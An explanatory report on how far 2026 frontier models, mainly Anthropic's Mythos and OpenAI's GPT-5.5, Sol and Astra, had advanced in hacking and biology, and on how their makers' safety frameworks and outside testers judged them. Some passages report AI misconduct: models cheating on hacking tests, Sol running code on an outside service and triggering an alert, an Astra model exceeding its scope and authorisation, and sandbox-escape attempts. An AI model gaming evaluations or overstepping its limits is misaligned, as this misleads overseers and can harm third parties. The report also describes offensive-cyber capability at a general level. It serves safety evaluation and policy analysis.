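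OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the Framework before any of its models reached Critical. It appears not to have done so. The rewrite was under way on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but two weeks later the company rated Astra with the 2025 definitions. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices. It also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use. This would shift much of the scrutiny from a model's release to its training.

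That same week, OpenAI scrapped the release of a newer Astra model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The stated problem was the model's behaviour, which a capability rating does not measure.

### Objections to the Framework

The most basic objection is that OpenAI writes the thresholds, applies them to its own products and can change them. Critical is a level on OpenAI's own scale, so outsiders can't use it to compare Astra with another company's model. OpenAI answers that it publishes its results, lets employees raise concerns about violations and brings in outside testers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and UK AISI examined Astra. But in the Framework, OpenAI promises outside evaluation of a model only when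 it thinks this is warranted and when it is "available and feasible", and no outside tester can overrule the company. OpenAI did give its own flagship model the worst rating and accept delays to its research, which counts somewhat in its favour.

The framework has also been criticized as vague. The 2025 AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the second version "clearly better but underspecified". It objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not say how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards would work, so the document did not commit the company to much. It added that the framework still did not specify what OpenAI would do if a model reached Critical, the gap that mattered a year later with Astra.

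OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The Framework describes its examples of safeguards as illustrative and says that many of the techniques need more research. That is a fair reason to avoid a rigid checklist in a young field, but without one it is harder to tell whether OpenAI has broken a promise.

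Mowshowitz worried more specifically that OpenAI had set the High threshold for cybersecurity too high, and that models might move quickly from High to Critical. OpenAI's ratings support the second concern. Its first Critical rating in cybersecurity came about seven months after its first High rating. In biology, 14 months after the first High rating, no OpenAI model had reached Critical. A short gap leaves the company little time to develop the stronger safeguards it will need.

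The Framework's most contested clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the clause to commercial pressure to release models quickly. The Framework allows an adjustment only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival.

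OpenAI reasons that its safeguards can do less good when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can easily be more protective than the rival. The main limit is then the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it meets that condition. *Path to Astra* defends the model's release on the strength of its safeguards and does not appeal to this clause.

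Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, shortly before its warnings about Mythos. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. OpenAI's clause on rivals rests on a similar concern, though its Framework kept the requirement to halt development at Critical. In August 2026 the companies openly disagreed about slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on, days before OpenAI described its pauses.

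## How good was Anthropic's Mythos at hacking?

Anthropic published most of the evidence behind its warnings on April 7, 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview. Its technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), reported that the model could find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits for them, when a user told it to.

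The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet access and gave Mythos a short request to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report, and a final copy of Mythos filtered out the trivial reports.

In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. That search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. With no human help after the initial request, Mythos also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave an attacker anywhere on the internet complete control of a vulnerable server. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training left the model searching overnight and found a working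 exploit in the morning.

Mythos could also exploit known flaws, which matters because many organisations install patches slowly. Given a list of 100 flaws that Linux developers already knew about, it picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those.

Mythos found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. Its working Linux exploits required the attacker to already have some access to the machine. It built the core of several web browser exploits alone, but the researchers worked with it to make some of them more severe.

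Outsiders could check little of this in April. Anthropic said it had found thousands more serious flaws, but software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it found, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so it could later prove that it already had them. Contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic extrapolated from this sample to estimate that it had found more than a thousand other critical flaws. The sample was probably not random, because Anthropic sent the most severe reports to reviewers first.

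### The gap between Mythos and Opus 4.6

Anthropic mostly compared Mythos with Opus 4.6, an earlier model already generally available. The table combines results from the technical post and Anthropic's system card.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description (1,507 tasks) | 67% | 83% |
| Take complete control of fully patched open-source software (about 7,000 starting points, one run each) | 0 | 10 |
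| Write an exploit for known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes in 250 attempts |

Mythos was moderately better than Opus 4.6 at reproducing known flaws and far better at turning flaws into attacks. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 was extremely good at finding flaws but generally had a success rate near zero at developing exploits by itself. Mythos's abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, not from training specifically to hack, so other companies could expect similar abilities as their own models improved.

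### What the Firefox test measured

The Firefox result drew the most detailed objections. Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox 147 and asked it to turn one into an exploit. The test therefore measured skill at writing exploits, not finding flaws. Mythos had five attempts per category and fully succeeded in 72.4% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 did so in 0.8%, according to hugobowne's *Firefox 147*, a transcription of Anthropic's charts.

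Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, whichever crash Mythos started from. When Anthropic removed those flaws and ran the test again, Mythos fully succeeded less than 5% of the time, according to critics. Anthropic gave the results of this second test only in a chart, and wrote that Mythos still did better than the earlier models. Firefox 148 had already fixed all the flaws in the test, including the two that critics describe as already patched.

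A real attacker needs only one route in, so choosing the most promising flaw is part of the skill, and Anthropic deliberately made it part of the task. The 72.4% therefore measures how reliably Mythos could use two unusually good flaws, not the share of Firefox flaws it could exploit, and the 181 successes include repeats of the same exploits. Across both versions of the test, Mythos used four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

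The target was also weaker than a real browser. Anthropic tested Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the code in web pages, without the sandbox that normally confines this code and without several other defences. Success in the test would not by itself have given an attacker control of a Firefox user's computer. Anthropic disclosed the missing defences in the system card but mentioned them only in a footnote to the technical post.

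Anthropic's claims in April were hard to check. Its technical post described a separate exploit that combined four flaws to escape a browser's sandboxes, but withheld the details because the flaws were still unpatched. Better evidence came in May, when *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 patched flaws in the JavaScript engine that Chrome uses. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built the benchmark and left one of the engine's main internal defences switched on.

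Mythos gained full control of the engine's process for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this for any flaw in the standard set-up, and the only other model on the scoreboard to succeed managed two with the help of proprietary software. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators verified the results. Full control of the process is comparable to taking over one browser tab, which falls short of taking over the computer.

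Cheng and colleagues also reported results on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws in widely used software. With a two-hour limit and the optional defences off, Mythos exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. The results on the two benchmarks largely rule out the possibility that Mythos's advantage over Opus 4.6 came from two convenient Firefox flaws.

### UK AISI's simulated network

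An exploit gets an attacker into one machine, but a serious attack on a company usually involves many. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* tested Mythos on this kind of attack using "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps across several machines and parts of the network, from exploring it to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish. In its system card, Anthropic put the figure at over 10 hours for what seems to be the same range.

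Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Because there were only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. UK AISI capped the amount of text the model could process in each attempt. Mythos was still improving as it approached the cap, so a better-funded attacker might get further.

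The range has no active defenders or defensive software, which make real attacks harder. It also doesn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

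Mythos failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Anthropic's system card also reports that Mythos found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox in a harder test by an outside partner.

Mythos had a clearer advantage over other models in long attacks than in short, separate exercises. Of the short exercises, it solved 73% of UK AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, it was broadly comparable to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 at the easier "apprentice" level.

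In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. It completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before, though by then OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had also taken over the whole corporate network in its best attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

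### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

Soon after the announcement, the security company AISLE argued that Anthropic was giving the model too much credit. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, showed eight other models the part of FreeBSD that contained Anthropic's headline flaw. All eight identified it, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens (fragments of text) to run. AISLE sells its own AI system for finding flaws, so it has a commercial interest in showing that customers don't need Mythos.

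The eight models included DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, or weights, and a light version of Google's Gemini, which nobody can download, so the common description of them as small open models is not quite right. The models did much worse on the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Only one of the eight fully explained it, and one classified the code as secure. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, observed that the prompt for that test pointed to the part of the code's behaviour that mattered.

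Recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small units of code) and one contains a serious flaw. A model that always detects the flaw, but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound functions, will produce one real finding and about 1,000 false alarms, and someone has to check them all. If a researcher shows the model only the flawed function, it has no chance to raise those false alarms and looks perfect. The researcher has also told the model where to look, which is much of the work in a large program.

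After a reader raised the problem, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one correctly called it safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. Fort acknowledged this weakness but argued that the software around a model, often called a harness, can compensate by dividing up the work and checking the results.

The security company Semgrep, in *Needles and haystacks* (2026), tested how much it helps to point models to the flawed code. It gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw, eight times per flaw. None found either flaw reliably, and Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. When Semgrep showed it only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 identified most elements of that flaw seven times and all of them once. Even providing the whole file helps a model a lot, because someone has already chosen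 that file from thousands.

Older models did more with a better harness. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, while GPT-5.4 reproduced only the FreeBSD one. Both models only partly reproduced two of Anthropic's other examples. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that small models then found the FreeBSD flaw again when they scanned whole codebases rather than code picked out for them.

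These were still searches for flaws that people knew existed. In August, APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reported new zero-days in important software, found using Opus 4.6, the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 and the downloadable Chinese model GLM 5.1. This is stronger evidence that Mythos was not necessary for finding serious flaws. It doesn't show that the other models could match Mythos at writing exploits. Fort didn't test that either, and he agreed that Mythos had a real advantage in the most creative part of writing them.

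### What happened when others used Mythos?

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed 22 security flaws that Opus 4.6 helped to find. After Mozilla tried an early version of Mythos, its next release fixed 271 more, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both stronger models and the harness that its engineers built between the two efforts. Opus 4.6 had also found an impressive number of flaws using that harness before Mythos replaced it.

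Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Attackers usually have to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection, so a high rating doesn't mean that a flaw could be used alone. Mozilla generally doesn't write exploits to check. Its logs showed that the models often tried to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign had closed. The 271 fixes are strong evidence that Mythos could find real flaws in heavily tested software, but weaker evidence that it could break into Firefox.

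Mythos did far less well on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to AISLE, only one of the five problems Mythos reported was a real flaw, and it was minor. Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, called Mythos a successful marketing stunt. The penetration tester's essay gives another reasonable explanation, which is that curl is small compared with a browser, and people and AI tools had already examined it very closely. But AISLE also reports that 12 more confirmed flaws followed, so Mythos may have missed some.

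The Apple exploit is better evidence of what the model could do for experts. In May, the security company Calif announced the first public exploit to take over the core of macOS on Apple's M5 chip despite a new memory protection. Calif, as quoted in Tsai's *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*, said Mythos helped find the flaws and assisted throughout. TechRadar's *'This work is a glimpse of what is coming'* reports that the work took five days and that Apple had spent five years building the protection. To use the exploit, an attacker would already need to be able to run programs on the Mac. It is hard to say how much Mythos contributed, because Calif's staff worked alongside it and no one has published a comparison with the same team using Opus 4.6.

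The most alarming claim came from Senator Mark Warner, who said at a Senate hearing on June 11 that Mythos had broken into "almost all" of the US government's classified systems within hours. He gave the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) as his source. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours during a test with intelligence agencies, but had not necessarily exploited them in that time (carried by SecurityWeek as *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*).

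The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and the report doesn't say what access the testers gave the model. The official's account is more consistent with UK AISI's caution about well-defended networks.

### Was Mythos far ahead of other models?

Anthropic's leaked draft had called Mythos far ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (Cloudflare, 2026) compares Mythos with other leading models, all of which the internet company ran through the same harness on its own code. Cloudflare had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. The other models found many of the same flaws, and sometimes reasoned about them better than Cloudflare expected, but typically stopped before producing a working attack. Mythos could combine several minor flaws into one serious exploit and then prove that it worked.

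Mythos was not ahead on some tasks. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested for one type of web flaw that exposes other users' records, and ranked Mythos 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws it found. The exact rank means little, because Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others and had used it through a product designed to look for many types of flaw. Still, Mythos should have done better if it had an overwhelming lead in every kind of hacking.

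In a different web test, the security company XBOW found that Mythos did substantially better than GPT-5.5 when the models had to work from the code alone, according to the penetration tester's essay. XBOW also said that GPT-5.5 was much cheaper and probably the better choice for most purposes.

In June, more than 100 security experts and executives told the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". They were asking the government to lift restrictions on the models, and their argument was stronger if attackers could already get similar help elsewhere. Newer competing models had also come out since April.

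The evidence supports Anthropic's claim for one important skill, writing exploits for difficult software. In April and May 2026, Mythos was far ahead of the other models tested at this. It was also the best at long attacks on a simulated network, but its lead was smaller and lasted only weeks. For finding flaws, "far ahead" is too strong, because older and cheaper models could do much of the same work with a good harness. Even the lead in writing exploits was likely to be temporary. Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

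## How good were OpenAI's models at hacking?

OpenAI was reporting fast progress in its models' hacking ability before Anthropic announced Mythos. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), it reported that capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. The comparison covers only two models, and only Codex-Max specialised in programming, which may explain part of the gain. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, so they could not have kept rising at that rate for long.

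### How fast were models improving?

UK AISI measures progress by the length of self-contained hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the estimated time a human expert would need. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's November 2025 estimate that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would become almost six times as long in a year, rather than almost three times.

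GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then did substantially better than either estimate implied. UK AISI could not tell whether they had started a faster trend, partly because its exercises had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 completed five of those six on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once UK AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. The institute keeps that limit low to compare new models with old ones.

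The task lengths are rough because UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the exercises and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Still, the estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model is left out. Results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Neither measure translates directly into danger, because the hacking exercises cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as harmful.

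### What did OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.5 find?

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on April 23, the day it released the model and briefed House staff, so the card is the best public evidence of what OpenAI knew about the model at the time.

By then the capture-the-flag test was no longer informative. OpenAI used only professional-level challenges and counted the best of 12 attempts. GPT-5.5 did so well that the company didn't run the test on GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that uses more computing power. GPT-5.5 did only slightly better than earlier models on CVE-Bench, a stricter test that measures how consistently a model can break into web applications without seeing their source code. Consistency matters in a real attack because many failed attempts can give the attacker away.

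GPT-5.5 improved more on OpenAI's cyber ranges, 15 scenarios in which the model has to plan and combine several weaknesses to reach a goal inside a simulated network. It passed 14, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4, 12 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It passed one scenario that both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 had failed, in which it had to discover the network's detection rules and then avoid triggering them. The one it failed involved forging a trusted certificate and redirecting network traffic to steal a key. OpenAI attributed the higher score to the model's persistence.

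However, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 trials. A model with a 15% chance of success in each trial would pass about 93% of the time, assuming the trials are independent (1 − 0.85^16 ≈ 0.93). If it had the same chance in every scenario, it would pass about 14 of the 15 on average, which is the score GPT-5.5 got. OpenAI published only whether the model passed each scenario, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.5 succeeded in most trials or failed in most of them.

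Chance also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.4 failed a firewall scenario that the older GPT-5.3-Codex passed, but it may not be less capable. A model with a 10% chance of passing each trial would fail all 16 almost a fifth of the time.

Lenient scoring makes sense for a safety test because a criminal group that attacks hundreds of companies can profit even if most of the attacks fail. But alert defenders might stop an attack after its first few failures. The score of 14 out of 15 is good evidence that GPT-5.5 could do these things, but it is a poor measure of how often it would succeed.

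### What did outside testers find?

Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra, reported average success rates, which avoid this problem. On Irregular's 11 long attack scenarios, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 26%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the scenarios at least once, and GPT-5.4 solved 5. The average cost of each success also fell by a factor of 2.7, which matters to an attacker who can pay for as many attempts as needed.

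On Irregular's short exercises, GPT-5.5 averaged 98% in simulated network attacks and 92% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 54% in evading detection. Irregular concluded that the model would significantly help novice and moderately skilled hackers, and could help even some experts. It also thought that the model's poor ability to stay hidden and avoid leaving traces would limit it in real attacks.

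UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of its expert-level exercises at least once in five attempts, plus or minus 12.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, plus or minus 19.8 points. The ranges overlap because there were few exercises (the percentages would fit 19 and 15 solved out of 21). With one attempt per exercise, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7%, the second-highest result UK AISI had recorded. The institute judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on these exercises, but said its lead was within the margin of error.

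GPT-5.5 also completed UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had never completed it, and Mythos had done so in three of ten. With so few attempts, GPT-5.5's true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the result does not show that Mythos was better. UK AISI reported in May that GPT-5.5, too, had completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The institute reached much the same conclusion about small, weakly defended networks as it had for Mythos, and GPT-5.5 also failed the test on a simulated industrial control system.

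CAISI's findings are the least dramatic. According to OpenAI's summary, the agency's experts saw a "marginal increase" in capability over GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, when they tried GPT-5.5 on tasks such as finding flaws and choosing targets. That phrase describes only the experts' hands-on work. CAISI also found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag challenges and on a test of finding vulnerabilities. Both results could be right if the main improvement was persistence, since an expert who guides a model step by step already provides much of that. Still, CAISI's findings are a reason to doubt that GPT-5.5 was a huge improvement for people who already knew how to hack.

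### Could GPT-5.5 find and exploit zero-days?

Most of these tests use flaws that were already known or planted in a simulated system. In OpenAI's hardest test, VulnLMP, models instead looked for new flaws in real, widely used and well-defended software, including browsers. They had the source code and could pursue many leads at once, for days if necessary. They had to choose where to look, build their own tools, discard misleading results and try to turn a flaw into an exploit.

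OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead, because a program can crash without having a serious flaw. For stronger evidence, the model had to reproduce the problem and show that the flaw affected security, using a checking system the model did not control.

GPT-5.5 kept searching for several days, and its best runs found credible flaws in how the software handles memory. In some cases it could also use a flaw to read memory it should not have seen, alter memory, or disrupt the order in which the program runs its instructions. Each of these abilities can be part of an exploit, but GPT-5.5 never combined them into a complete, working one without help.

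OpenAI thought GPT-5.5's main obstacle was poor judgement rather than the number of places it could search. The model was bad at deciding which leads to pursue further and at recognising flaws that could do no worse than crash a program. Mythos had its clearest lead here in April, though OpenAI and Anthropic used different targets and methods, so their results aren't directly comparable.

### Did the results justify High rather than Critical?

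OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity. A model qualifies as High if it can automate either entire attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws. To be rated Critical, it must be able to develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems or devise new kinds of attack on hardened targets, in either case without human help.

| GPT-5.5 result | Evidence for High | Evidence about Critical |
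|---|---|---|
| 14 of 15 OpenAI range scenarios | Moderate: the model can carry out whole attacks, but perhaps unreliably | Weak: the scenarios rely on weaknesses that are common in practice |
| Irregular's short exercises and 7 of 11 long scenarios | Strong for finding and exploiting flaws | Some evidence against: the model was poor at evasion and operational security |
| UK AISI's expert exercises | Strong for skill at individual tasks | Little: the exercises are self-contained |
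| One complete run in ten on UK AISI's corporate network | Moderate: the attack was complete, but the network was weakly defended | Little: the network had no active defenders |
| CAISI's marginal increase | Little: GPT-5.3-Codex was already High | Some evidence against a leap to a new level |
| VulnLMP | Strong: the model automated much of the research | The best evidence against: it produced no complete exploit |

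The case for a High rating is good, mainly because of the second condition. Irregular thought GPT-5.5 might remove some obstacles to large-scale operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws, which is almost the wording of OpenAI's definition. The first condition is more doubtful because UK AISI's network was not reasonably hardened.

The case against a Critical rating depends heavily on VulnLMP, and a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. GPT-5.5, like Mythos, kept improving with more tokens up to UK AISI's limit of 100 million per attempt on its cyber ranges, so more tokens might have helped in VulnLMP too. But if the main obstacle was judgement, more of the same kind of search might not have been enough.

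Later evidence made GPT-5.5 look somewhat more dangerous. In July, Irregular reported results from FrontierCyber, a newer test of attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 205 challenges, or about 5%, and none of the 12 hardest. It had also already found the most severe zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found. These results are still well short of the Critical threshold, which requires exploits for "many" hardened systems.

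OpenAI had less evidence that GPT-5.5 fell short of the second Critical condition, devising new kinds of attack. It argued that the model could not meet this condition because it had done poorly in other tests at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities. But an attacker can also devise a new strategy that combines known flaws, stolen passwords and careless staff. OpenAI's range scenarios don't settle whether GPT-5.5 could do this, because they use familiar weaknesses. The High rating was still probably right.

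A model must work without human help to be rated Critical, but a skilled person working with a High model can achieve something close to what a Critical model does alone. In August, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had used that model to find two zero-days in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, which together could let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. OpenAI had rated the underlying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI had also not rated any model Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so a model rated below Critical may still be able to attack a real company.

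### How soon were April's scores out of date?

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, describes a new set of 63 capture-the-flag challenges, chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%, which left little room to measure further improvement. Sol also completed UK AISI's corporate network attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5 in the same comparison.

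| Model | Irregular's long scenarios solved at least once | Average success rate | Complete runs on UK AISI's corporate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 11 | 9% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 11 | 26% | 1, 2 or 3 of 10, depending on the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 11 | 28% | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% | – |

Irregular saw much less progress from GPT-5.5 to Sol than UK AISI did, judging Sol's hacking abilities to be on par with GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. Sol could not finish another UK AISI range, "Doing Life", which resembles the corporate network but has antivirus software on every machine. It reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. In VulnLMP, Sol got further than GPT-5.5 with one memory flaw but still produced no complete exploit, so OpenAI kept the rating at High.

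UK AISI also caught both models trying to cheat in its hacking tests, GPT-5.5 in 15% of samples and Sol in 12%. During one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. Testers who miss such attempts may overestimate a model's skill, and the rule-breaking is also worrying in itself.

Astra, released in September, did what GPT-5.5 could not. OpenAI gave it a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra's first working attack on a browser took 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from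 limited access to the machine.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome engine flaws on which Mythos had gained full control 21 times in the spring. OpenAI warned that Astra's score may be inflated because its training data probably included information about some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI then built a new set from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and found two more zero-days during the test.

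Irregular's results also point to a real improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the hardest group. OpenAI stopped using most of the tests behind GPT-5.5's rating within five months. It retired its capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench because models had become too good at them, and it replaced VulnLMP with other tests.

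On December 1, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The institute had deliberately left a route for attackers in its earlier corporate network. It left none in Zero Energy and reviewed the security of the network's design, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A model could get through only by finding a path the designers had not intended.

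GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while Sol never succeeded, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

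UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same help. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July, had failed every time even with those advantages.

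## Could OpenAI's models help someone make a biological weapon?

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on biology with written questions and computer-based design tasks. None of the tests involved laboratory work, so they could show that the model gave good advice, but not that a user could follow it. GPT-5.5 was very good at explaining why virology experiments had failed. It was weaker at correcting common laboratory procedures and poor at protein and DNA design tasks.

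### What did the biology tests measure?

For the virology test, OpenAI used 350 questions about laboratory problems. Every model it tested beat the median expert, who scored 22.1%. That score looks low partly because the marking is strict. OpenAI explained when it published its GPT-5.6 results that each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed at best about one time in 16.

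Beating the median expert is still a fairly low standard. In the later document, OpenAI described 22.1% as the mean, not the median, and used a threshold of 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%, above both figures.

Another test used 108 questions about common published procedures. OpenAI inserted a serious error into each procedure, described the bad result, and asked the model how to fix it. The comparison score, from 19 scientists with PhDs, was 54%. All the models scored lower, and even Sol reached only 43.5%.

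Models beat experts on specialised virology but lose to them on common procedures. One possible reason is that the virology questions list the possible answers, while the procedures test makes the model come up with its own. The expert baselines also differ. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with a typical expert on the virology test. The 54% baseline on the procedures test is harder to beat because it represents either the experts' consensus or an expert at the 80th percentile (OpenAI's two documents differ on which).

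OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific also wrote 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which people normally learn from colleagues or from their own failed attempts. The most common expert answer was correct on 48 questions, or 80%. GPT-5.5 scored below 80% when OpenAI left out refusals and above 84% when it counted them as correct. GPT-5.5 Pro answered 49 questions correctly, or 81.67%, which is effectively a tie with the experts.

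The remaining troubleshooting test is probably the most informative. Scientists wrote 52 procedures from their own laboratory work, changing several steps if a procedure had been published, and introduced realistic mistakes. These versions aren't online, so a model can't do well by reproducing memorized text. OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the GPT-5.6 models scored above it.

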